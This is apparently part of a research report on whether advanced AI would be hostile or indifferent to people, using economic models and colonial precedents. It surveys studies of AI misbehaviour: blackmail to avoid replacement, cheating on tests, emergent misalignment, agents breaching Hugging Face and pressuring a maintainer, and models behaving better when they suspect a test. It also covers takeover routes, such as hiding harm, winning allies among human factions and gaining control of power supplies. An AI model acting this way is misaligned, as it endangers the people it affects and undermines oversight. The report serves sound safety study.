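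In the first case, people move second. If the AI steals the zinc, they can put up with it, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for instance by fining it or cutting off its computing power. The AI would most like to steal unpunished, then to buy the zinc, and last to steal and be punished. People will punish it only if doing so hurts them less than the theft did. The AI foresees what they will do, so it buys the zinc if they would punish it and steals if they wouldn't.

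Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength. People can move some of their production to another AI's territory if the local one robs them. Suppose the local AI gets 10 units by taking everything once and 2 units a period afterwards, because producers have left. If it takes only a share, they stay and it gets 6 units every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a unit next period is worth to it now. Call the first haul S, the later pickings s and the regular share T. The AI takes the share if

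δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With these figures, the AI holds back only if 8δ ≥ 4, so it plunders unless it is patient enough that δ is at least 0.5. The argument works only if a rival would take less than the local AI would by plundering, which Thompson assumes. But Congolese villagers who fled to French territory often met the same system there.

In the third case, one AI dominates and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an "encompassing interest". A bandit passing through takes everything, but a ruler who expects to stay gains from his subjects' prosperity and taxes them at a rate that keeps them working. The inequality is the same, except that the AI's later takings fall because people lose the incentive to produce. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, since it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan. He thinks it might limit its own power to tax if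 that encouraged people to produce more.

In the last case, the AI has no long-term stake. It meets people once and would rob them of anything they had. People respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Thompson takes this case from Peter Leeson's study of bandits and traders in late precolonial west central Africa. If a completed trade is worth 8 units to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI pays in advance when it values a unit delivered later at 0.75 or more of a unit now.

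| Situation | What people can do | What a patient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Punish theft | Buys the zinc, patient or not |
| Several equally strong AIs | Move production to a rival | Takes a limited share |
| One dominant AI that expects to stay | Produce less if robbed | Taxes them |
| An AI with one chance to rob them | Produce only for subsistence | Pays in advance |

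Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't impose credible sanctions and have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. He says that people do progressively worse from one case to the next. His payoffs don't quite support this, since a trade on credit earns people the market price while a tax earns them nothing.

The Congo is a harder test for the last two cases. Leopold was the sole ruler of a territory he expected to keep, which should have led him to tax it carefully. Some of the plunder is explained by his short-term approach to rubber, and the agents he ruled through had even shorter horizons. Thompson's AI has neither problem if it controls its own copies, so Olson's logic may apply better to it than to Leopold.

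Trade on credit is a weaker restraint. Thompson argues that an AI cannot steal what people have not yet made, but Leopold's soldiers came close to doing so when they took a man's wife hostage and sent him into the forest for rubber. Thompson does consider slavery, and replies that a patient owner would feed, heal and educate people if that raised their output, and would avoid torture that lowered it. The owner's self-interest would give people some protection against gratuitous cruelty, but none against cruelty that makes them work harder. With this reply, Thompson also gives up the claim that people can simply refuse to produce.

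### When people use more than they produce

All four cases assume that the AI wants what people make. In the third, its options include trading with people, robbing them or taxing them, but not removing them and using their land, metal and energy itself. The numbered argument in the report's first section was about that missing option.

Suppose the dominant AI gets 6 units a period from taxing people. It could instead spend 20 units now to replace them with machines, then get 7 units a period from the same resources. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, one unit every period forever is worth 10 units now. Taxing is then worth 60 and replacement 70 − 20 = 50, so the AI keeps taxing. With δ at 0.99, taxing is worth 600 and replacement 700 − 20 = 680, so the AI gets rid of the people. Patience makes the AI less likely to rob people for a quick gain, but once replacement is possible, it also makes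 the AI more willing to accept a large initial loss for a lasting improvement.

Thompson's defence, in a footnote, is comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better than people at everything, including making zinc, its computing power may be worth more on interstellar engineering, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to people. This is a sound argument about how to divide work among workers who will be there anyway, but it doesn't show that their output is worth more than the resources that keep them alive. If a man makes zinc worth 5 units to the AI and lives on resources from which machines could make 8, the AI loses 3 units by keeping him, even though he has a comparative advantage in zinc. Similarly, once the car arrived, most horses cost more to keep than their work was worth.

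A rough calculation suggests how productive people might have to be for an AI to keep them for their work. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, including pasture. A solar farm of that size yields something like 30 to 60 kilowatts on average, enough to run a few dozen of today's AI chips. An AI that had to choose between feeding a person and powering those chips would therefore keep the person for their work only if they produced more than the chips did. This comparison understates people's relative value in some ways, since much pasture is poor ground for anything else, chips have to be made as well as powered, and an AI could grow food on far less land. It also assumes that land and energy are scarce. While the AI has unused desert to build on, supporting people takes little that it needs, and even modest work may be reason enough to keep them.

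Thompson's assumption is therefore most plausible early on, when machines cannot yet run mines and power stations unaided and people have skills that the AI lacks. He allows that an AI might need nothing from humans, and suggests that people could then pay it to do less harm, as a town might pay a factory to pollute less. But such an AI would want nothing that people make, and it could take anything they owned that it did want.

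### Who an AI's audience could be

An AI's reputation matters first with its developers, who can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. They may do so because it has harmed other people, or merely because its conduct embarrasses them. Governments can act through the developers. These restraints work only if someone notices what the AI has done, and an AI that handles its own records can control what others find out more easily than Leopold could.

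Later the audience may shrink to the people the AI still needs, such as those who run its power supply or make its chips. Their leverage may not protect anyone else. Most of Leopold's soldiers were Africans, and colonial powers generally relied on local intermediaries. MacDonald estimated that the probability of attacks on civilians was 34 percentage points higher in colonies ruled through local authorities than in those ruled directly without many settlers. An AI could treat one country or company well in exchange for help against the rest. Human factions would restrain it more effectively if each refused to help it attack the others, but a faction that expects to be on the winning side has little reason to commit to that.

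Other AIs could be the most powerful observers of how an AI treats humans, and the only ones to last. Whether they would protect people depends on their goals. An AI that cared about humans, or needed their work, might punish another AI for harming them, although its concern would also make them useful to the other AI as hostages. Indifferent AIs would more probably keep rules among themselves and exclude humans from them, as European states did with colonial peoples.

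An AI that destroyed humanity would not necessarily frighten off potential partners, because how an agent treats the helpless is weak evidence of how it will treat an equal who can retaliate. Britain made its entente with France while French companies were holding hostages in the Congo basin, and the British did not take this as a sign that the French would break their word.

A better argument relies on very small chances. Suppose an AI could keep the Earth lit by giving up half a billionth of its sunlight. Suppose it also sees a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a stronger power that cares how it treated humans and would punish it for killing them by taking a thousandth of its resources. Its expected loss from killing them is then a billionth of its resources, which is more than it would gain from the extra light. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare could spare people for this reason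 alone. However, it would also have to consider powers that might object to people's survival, and the chance that people would interfere with its plans. Nobody can say which of these tiny probabilities is largest.

Most of these restraints are temporary. As long as developers can switch an AI off and it depends on human workers, an indifferent AI has much the same reasons to behave well as a kind one. But the indifferent AI also has reasons to shorten this period by hiding harm, automating the work that people do for it and getting control of its own power supply. Its promises would not protect people after the period ended. Thompson's dominant AI might keep a promise to tax lightly for as long as it wanted what people produced, but it would have no further reason to do so once machines could replace them.

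## Signs of hostility and indifference in current AI systems

Fear of punishment or a need for human help can make an indifferent AI behave well, but only while they last. After that, its conduct depends on its attitudes toward people. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would neither hate nor love us more than a decade before companies began training large AI models on much of the internet. Those models learn to continue the writing of people who loved, despised and hated one another, and they might have picked up some of the same attitudes, which researchers can now look for.

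### Amodei's objection to the single-minded optimizer

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the usual story of AI catastrophe is too simple. In that story, developers train a model to pursue many goals in many settings. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general, and it disempowers or destroys humanity as a side effect.

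Amodei objects that this story assumes a system "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". His company's researchers have found models to be much more complicated than that. In his account, a model picks up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from human writing, and later training mostly selects one or more of these rather than giving the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do its work, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from its goal alone.

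Amodei doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because a model that can take on a human character can take on a bad one. Science fiction about AIs rebelling might lead a model to expect that it will rebel too. A model might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals or have driven some species to extinction. It might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. It might develop a violent or paranoid personality. Or it might be power-hungry in the way of people who like the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than anything evil masterminds are trying to achieve.

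Few of these AIs would be indifferent in the sense of giving human welfare zero weight. The AI avenging animals would harm people because it thought they deserved it, as humans who commit moral violence do. The one that believed it was playing a game would resemble the official who signs a harmful order because he thinks nobody lives on the land, and it might stop if someone convinced it that the other players were real. The mastermind would enjoy being above people, which is closer to contempt. An AI that rebelled because AIs in stories rebel might have no settled attitude toward people.

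Amodei offers these as possibilities. He thinks misalignment is a real risk, though not inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He adds in a footnote that the simple story rests on other doubtful assumptions, which should make people less worried about that story and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei's essay does not engage with the pessimists' actual arguments and deals only with modest gains in capability. The complaint is fair where Amodei calls single-mindedness a hidden assumption, because some pessimists argue for it, based on what an AI would need to achieve very difficult things. But their argument is about future systems, and Amodei's description of present ones can be right whether or not that argument succeeds.

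### How Anthropic looked for emotions in a model

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company released in September 2025. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", the researchers had the model write short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They extracted the typical pattern of activations for each emotion and called it an emotion vector.

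A pattern found this way might only reflect the use of certain words. To check, the researchers ran the vectors over a large, varied collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages linked to its emotion. They also wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says he has taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

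The researchers could also steer the model by adding a multiple of a vector, such as the one for anger, to its activations while it worked, or by subtracting it. A larger multiple gave a stronger push. This let them test whether a pattern affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. Given pairs of tasks from a list of 64, the model tended to prefer those that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Adding such a vector while the model read an option made it choose that option more often.

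Anthropic attributes such patterns to the way models are trained. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model predicts human writing better if it keeps track of anger. Developers later train the model to play an assistant, but they cannot specify its behavior in every situation. The model, which Anthropic compares to a method actor, may fill the gaps with what it learned about people.

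They also say that none of this shows whether the model feels anything. This matters little for telling care from hostility, which we judge by the model's choices. A more important limit is that the vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the current text. If Claude writes a story about a furious man, the "angry" vector tracks him and may go back to tracking Claude when the story ends. Hatred in people usually lasts and has a particular target, and nothing in these results shows a model with that kind of hostility.

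*Gemotions* set out to repeat the work with Google's Gemma4-31B, using 171,000 generated stories. Anyone can download that model, so researchers outside the companies can now study these patterns.

### Desperation and blackmail

Anthropic's researchers then used the vectors on a test from earlier work. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads in company emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does this.

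The "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading other people's desperate emails. It rose again as the model wrote its response, peaked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail, and went back to normal when the model returned to routine emails. Steering with "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Reducing the "nervous" vector also raised the blackmail rate, as though the model had become less hesitant.

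The same two vectors also affected how often the model cheated. The researchers gave it programming tasks that it could not honestly complete, such as summing a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Steering with "desperate" led to more of these tricks, and steering with "calm" led to fewer.

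Desperation therefore pushed the model towards instrumental harm. Blackmail could keep Alex running, and a trick could pass the tests. The executive's distress was useful to Alex only because it might make him cancel the replacement. A person with no ill will towards anyone might do the same things if frightened enough.

### Anger and the loss of leverage

Steering with the "anger" vector had a less regular effect. A moderate amount raised the blackmail rate, but with a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair.

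By revealing the secret, Alex destroyed its leverage over the executive. A blackmailer has power only while the secret is kept, because the victim complies to stop it from getting out. Once everyone knows, the executive has nothing to gain by sparing Alex and a new reason to get rid of it.

Some invented figures show what this implies about motive. Suppose staying in service is worth 100 units to the model. Blackmail works 60 per cent of the time and costs the executive 20 units of welfare. Exposing him keeps the model in service only 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because the scandal delays the replacement, and costs him 120. With w as the welfare weight, the scores are

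blackmail: 60 − 20w

exposure: 10 − 120w

An agent would prefer exposure to blackmail only if w is below −0.5. An agent that was indifferent to the executive, or mildly disliked him, would choose blackmail. One that chose exposure would be giving up most of its chance of survival to make him suffer, which would make it hostile by the test proposed earlier.

This also explains how moderate steering with the anger vector could increase blackmail while strong steering reduced it. A little anger might remove a restraint or make the weight slightly negative, and blackmail would still be the agent's better plan in either case. Only a strongly negative weight changes which harm the agent prefers. Moderate steering alone would not have distinguished anger from desperation.

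Another possible explanation is that strong steering simply makes a model worse at planning, and that this led it to expose the affair. One output is slight evidence against this. When the researchers strongly reduced the "calm" vector, the model wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." It sounded agitated but still chose the option that served its goal. A better control would be to steer just as strongly with a vector unrelated to anger and see whether the model also gave up its leverage by exposing the affair.

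The model might also have been punishing a wrongdoer, or have thought the company ought to know. Angry characters in fiction often expose adulterers, and the vector came from stories about angry characters. Under the formula, an agent that gives up its own advantage to punish someone is acting with a negative weight towards that person, even if it would treat an innocent person kindly.

Researchers produced this behaviour by raising a number inside an unreleased model, so it is no evidence that Claude is hostile by default. The experiments on people left open whether models trained on human writing pick up anything that works like anger. This model did, and when its anger was strong enough, it chose harm that defeated its own purpose.

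The same vector can also become active when a request would harm other people. One user asked Claude to help increase engagement among young people with low incomes who tend to spend heavily, and the "angry" vector was active throughout Claude's reasoning as it recognized what was wrong with the request. An indifferent assistant would have no reason to react this way, but a model could also represent what a decent person would feel while giving the young people's welfare little weight.

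### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that developers could make an assistant hostile by accident. They took a well-behaved model and trained it further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. When they then asked the model a set of open questions unrelated to code, it gave alarming answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. It also gave some users dangerous advice.

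In one control, the users in the training examples explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples hardly misbehaved, even though the code was the same. The kind of character the assistant's actions imply seems to matter more than the actions themselves, and helping a teacher prepare a lesson doesn't suggest malice the way sabotaging a trusting user does.

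Amodei describes a similar case at Anthropic. Researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Claude cheated and then, as he puts it, decided that it must be a "bad person" and began behaving destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite cheating, saying that this would help the company find faults in the environments. Claude could then exploit those faults and still be a good character. Some critics say such experiments trap a model into misbehaving. Amodei answers that this one used the company's real training environments, and that ordinary training may contain many such traps that nobody has noticed.

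Emergent misalignment is hard to explain by indifference alone. A model that had learned only to write bad code, and was indifferent to people, would have no reason to recommend enslaving them. But an answer in a chat window is weak evidence of hostility, because the model gives up nothing by producing it. Unlike the model that exposed the affair, these models never had to choose between hurting someone and achieving a goal. When a harmful answer is as easy to give as a harmless one, even slight ill will could tip a model towards the harmful one, and so could a habit of giving bad answers with no attitude behind it.

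### Models that describe themselves as harmful

A direct way to find out whether a model has taken on a bad character is to ask it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tried this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then trained the same copies on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

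At each stage they measured how harmful the model's answers were, which options it said it would prefer in hypothetical situations, and whether it rated itself as harmful. They scored each measure from 0 to 1, and for harmful answers they counted only the worst of ten replies to each question. Before any of this training, the models averaged 0.07 for harmful answers and chose no harmful options.

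| Training | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rating as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and harmful answers had a correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model can give useful information about its own safety. But anyone relying on the trivia models' stated intentions would have thought the corrective training had worked. After that training, the models stated almost no harmful intentions, yet their answers were still six times as harmful as at the start (second row of the table). The smaller models accounted for most of this gap.

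These measures also fail to separate hostility from indifference. One question is about what the model would prefer when harm is a possible side effect of its actions, and the bad option is "Accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals". An indifferent agent would choose that option because it accepts any harm that helps, and a hostile agent would choose it too, though it would want to go further. When the researchers invited the misaligned models to reflect freely on their goals, some of the answers were openly anti-human. That fits indifference less well, but a model that has learned to play a villain would also give such answers.

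### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

In a later study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some models behave harmfully but describe themselves as good. They trained six copies of the model Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad material. They then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

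The copies trained on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and bad medical advice picked the misaligned AI in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. This was accurate, because they gave a harmful answer to about nine in ten questions when given ten attempts at each. The copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the aligned AI in every trial, even though they gave harmful answers to 65, 97 and 92 per cent of the questions, respectively.

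The researchers also showed each copy one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial copy picked its own answer 99 per cent of the time when that answer was very harmful, but tended to pick the alternative when its own answer was harmless. The insecure code copy picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when it was harmless and 14 per cent of the time when it was very harmful.

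The result for insecure code conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to. On a graded scale, Weckauff's three flattering copies rated themselves somewhat worse than the original model, at 0.28 to 0.41 instead of 0.04, much as the GPT-4.1 copies trained on code had done. The change disappeared when they had to choose between two descriptions, so a test that used only that question would have missed it.

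Weckauff and colleagues think that some kinds of training strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. Their preliminary analysis of the models' activations supports this, since the pattern associated with harmful answers is almost independent of the one associated with a bad self-rating. Even the copies that describe themselves accurately may not be doing so through introspection, because a model playing a malicious assistant can say it is malicious just because the character would say so. Most of the experiments used one model, though a second, Llama 3.1 70B, showed a similar split.

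The word "persona" may suggest more unity than these models have. When we call a person malicious, we expect his actions, his opinion of himself and his plans to be consistent. In these models they were not, so it is hard to say whether such a system hates anyone. The safest description is that it does hostile things in some settings and not in others.

### Stories about AI in the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Amodei's worry about science fiction fairly directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied how AI was described in the text. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. For two more, they added millions of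 artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, describing AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two options. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

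| What the model read about AI | Bad option, situations covered in the documents | Bad option, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Added stories of badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected what the models chose when they answered as an AI. Text about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect than text about badly behaved ones, and the effect of the latter did not spread to new situations. Random choice would produce the bad option half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent are hard to interpret as signs of ill will. Text about well-behaved AIs seems instead to have given the models a preference for the good option that they had mostly lacked.

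The good examples still helped after the researchers gave all four models the same assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on those examples chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one first trained on ordinary text. The model first trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

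The experiment's bad options were designed to be useful for many goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, so it measured a willingness to seek power, which an indifferent AI would share, rather than a wish to hurt people. It also used small models and multiple-choice questions. It does weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI is unlikely to absorb values merely because its training text mentions them, since these models' answers shifted a long way without any reward for shifting.

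### The incidents of summer 2026

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the laboratory and affected real people. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

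If METR is right, the agents wanted to learn something about their score and expected to find it at Hugging Face, so their motive had nothing to do with the people there. Similarly, the inhabitants in the land example happened to live where an agent wanted to build. This is instrumental harm, and the finding contains no sign of hostility, since an agent that wanted to hurt the company would have had little reason to care about a scorer.

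Disregard is a better description, but it could mean several things. The agents were indifferent in the strict sense only if they gave the company's interests no weight. They may have given those interests a small weight that the prospect of a better score outweighed. Or they may never have considered that anyone would be worse off, particularly if they thought everything they encountered was part of the exercise, like Amodei's player in a video game.

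The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in the same month that agents had put pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project, the person who decides which changes go into the software. Pressure works only if it bothers the target, so an agent that applies it is using that person's discomfort. This resembles the threats and terror discussed in earlier sections, though on a far smaller scale, and like them it doesn't require hatred. An agent that kept up the pressure after the maintainer had given in would be showing a sign of something worse.

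So the reported motives fit the saying better than the laboratory results do. In both incidents, the systems appear to have been pursuing a goal other than harming people. But these are only two cases, and an agent with a task to finish will nearly always have an instrumental reason for what it does. Hostility in such an agent could easily go unnoticed as long as harming people and completing the task required the same actions.

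### How far to trust a model's stated reasoning

Much of the evidence about motive in cases like these comes from what the agents wrote. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators can read this reasoning, but it may not accurately reflect what drove the behaviour.

Anthropic's programming experiment shows that a model's text may not reveal what is driving its behavior. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and its text was full of outbursts. When they increased the "desperate" vector, cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was calm and methodical, with no sign of desperation. The researchers knew the cause because they had changed the vectors themselves, but an investigator who had only the log in those cases would have seen calm calculation.

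A hostile motive could presumably be hidden in the same way, even if the log contains no angry words. Conversely, a model that has slipped into the role of a villain may say it hates humanity when hatred had little to do with why it acted as it did.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which can make them look kinder in evaluations than they are. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's evaluations. When researchers altered a test model's internal beliefs so that it thought the situation was real, it behaved worse.

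Agents' actions offer a partial check on what they write. If the agents were after the scorer, they should have lost interest in Hugging Face once they understood the scorer or found that it was not there. Activations offer another check. Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a surge of desperation or panic would prompt a closer look at its output. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from a neuroscience group at Stanford, compares this to psychiatric monitoring, while doubting how much the vectors can teach anyone about emotion in biological brains. Anthropic also warns developers against training models to suppress emotional expression, because a model might only learn to hide the pattern, making it harder to read.

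### Whether these attitudes would last

Even if we understood today's models perfectly, we might learn little about how a much more powerful one would behave. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like a brain, accepts that current language models are mostly not ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that this is because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless.

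Byrnes thinks imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know. To get that far, it would have to pursue certain outcomes by searching for whatever actions bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. Such a search tends to turn decent goals into ruthless ones. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and wanting someone to be happy becomes a plan to maximize the probability of his happiness, by drugging him if necessary. People evolved social instincts that restrain this tendency, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to give an AI the equivalent. He therefore expects a superintelligence to treat people's lives with "callous indifference", whether or not developers build it from language models.

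Byrnes illustrates this by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they would invent new sciences, as humanity did. To succeed, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. He argues that this method would have to select for what works, and that over the centuries it would dilute whatever the models had learned from human writing until hardly any was left.

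A commenter on the post replies that developers already train language models more and more by trial and error, and that a system that starts from human imitation might become very capable while keeping humanlike goals. People also invented their sciences by pursuing outcomes, while keeping their social instincts. The commenter grants that developers could still accidentally make such a system ruthless.

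If Byrnes is right, the original saying would become true only after a period in which AIs did show something like love and hate. The anger in Sonnet 4.5 would fade along with the kindness. Anthropic found that the emotion vectors came from the first stage of training and survived the second, though the second stage made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "exasperated" less active. Their survival counts slightly against rapid dilution, but the second stage was designed to produce a pleasant assistant and was very different from a thousand years in the box.

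## Which historical precedents carry over to AI

Nobody can yet observe how an AI would treat people who could no longer switch it off, so writers often turn to history. They have compared AI to conquistadors, colonial governments and beekeepers, and they disagree about what to conclude from the comparisons.

A historical case is a good guide to AI only if the things that caused the harm, and the things that limited it, would be present again. There are five to check:

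- motive: whether an AI would have the strong side's reasons for doing harm
- need: whether the strong side needed its victims alive, for instance to work
- restraints: whether sympathy, reputation or outside pressure held the strong side back, and whether they would hold back an AI
- division: whether the strong were rivals or a single power
- power gap: whether the victims could hit back

A precedent can carry over to AI in some respects but not others. Germany neglected its Soviet prisoners, then began to feed them a little better once it wanted their labour. An AI with robots might neglect humans in the same way, but it would have no reason to make the same improvement because it wouldn't need their labour.

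### The Spanish conquests

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million. Many of the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours hated them, and some joined Cortés, especially the people of Tlaxcala. The emperor Moctezuma let him into the capital, Tenochtitlan, where Cortés took him hostage. A Spanish force twice the size of his own then arrived to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and enlisted the survivors. In 1520 the city's people rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés came back the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city after a long siege.

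Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, as a civil war was ending. He arranged a meeting with the emperor Atahualpa, ambushed him, gave orders through him for some months and then killed him. The Spaniards ruled through puppet emperors and fought one another, and they did not crush the last Inca resistance until 1572.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) treats the three conquerors as evidence about AI. Afonso de Albuquerque seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even if it starts with few resources, knows little about the place and quarrels internally. Its advantage in technology and cunning need not be huge, so an AI might not need miraculous weapons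 either. In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a way of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might take over by advising one human faction against the others until the AI was in charge.

Commenters objected that smallpox was the main reason the Spaniards won. In Peru it arrived before Pizarro, probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, and so set off the civil war. In Mexico it came in 1520, after Cortés had already taken Moctezuma hostage, and it killed his native allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He also argued that even if disease had cut the Native Americans' strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have conquered a region a thousand times their size, rather than ten thousand times. His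 critics answered that an epidemic that kills rulers and officers can leave a society with much less than a tenth of its strength. But the 90 per cent figure describes a century of decline, so neither side should apply it to the Aztec army of 1521. Disease seems to explain more about the conquest of Peru than about that of Mexico.

Another objection is that Kokotajlo chose conquerors who succeeded. He answers that three such men from one small corner of Europe, within about thirty years, can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. When asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around, found little and starved. There were also outright defeats. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, a Chinese fleet beat the Portuguese near Canton in 1521, and the Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish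 governor in 1553 and stayed independent for three more centuries. These cases don't refute Kokotajlo, because he claims only that such conquests happen occasionally. But his examples can't be used to estimate how likely an AI takeover is.

The Spanish conquests concern whether an AI could win, which is a separate question from what it would do to people afterwards. The Spaniards wanted the conquered people's labour. Macmillan's *Indigenous Population Loss and Economic Exploitation* describes the encomienda, a grant that let a conquistador's follower make a group of native people work and pay him tribute. In return he owed them food, shelter and Christian instruction. A law of 1512 called for fair treatment, but the abuses continued. Spanish counts of the native population on Hispaniola fell from about 60,000 in 1508 to about 26,000 in 1514, before the island's first recorded smallpox epidemic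 in 1518.

The population decline across the Americas was so large that Koch, Brierley and Maslin (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, investigated whether forests growing back over abandoned fields had cooled the planet by 0.15°C. They estimate that 60 million people lived there in 1492, according to The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019). By the early 1600s, 56 million had died, about 90 per cent of the population, according to the World Economic Forum's *European colonisation of the Americas might have caused global cooling* (2019). The demographer Livi Bacci (2005), in *La catastrofe non era un destino* ("The catastrophe was not destiny"), suggests a smaller starting population, perhaps 30 or 40 million, which fell to fewer than ten million.

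Eurasian diseases are the widely accepted explanation for the fall in Hispanic America's indigenous population after the conquest. But Livi-Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*, notes that people who saw the decline also blamed forced labour, overwork, war and the disruption of ordinary life. These probably made the diseases deadlier, since a sick farmer the Spaniards had sent to a mine could not rest or plant food for his family.

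Most of the deaths were therefore a by-product of the conquest. The Spaniards did not intend the epidemics and lost workers because of them. This fits the saying about indifference fairly well. The important difference is that a capable AI would foresee such effects and, if it were indifferent, carry on anyway. Nobody in the sixteenth century knew what caused smallpox, so the conquerors resembled the official who signs an order without knowing whom it hurts.

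The conquerors also did harm that indifference does not explain. According to Winter's *Conquest*, the Dominican friar Bartolomé de Las Casas accused them of taking pleasure in the slaughter. Las Casas himself held an encomienda until he gave it up in 1514. Virginia Tech's teaching notes on his *History of the Indies* place him among reformist clergy who idealized the native peoples and demonized the Spaniards, so he was not a neutral witness. But his career shows that some Spaniards sympathized with the native peoples and that others in Spain listened to them. In 1542 the crown issued laws meant to phase out the encomienda, partly because it did not want its colonists to become independent lords. Colonists in Peru revolted and killed the viceroy, and the crown withdrew the most important provision.

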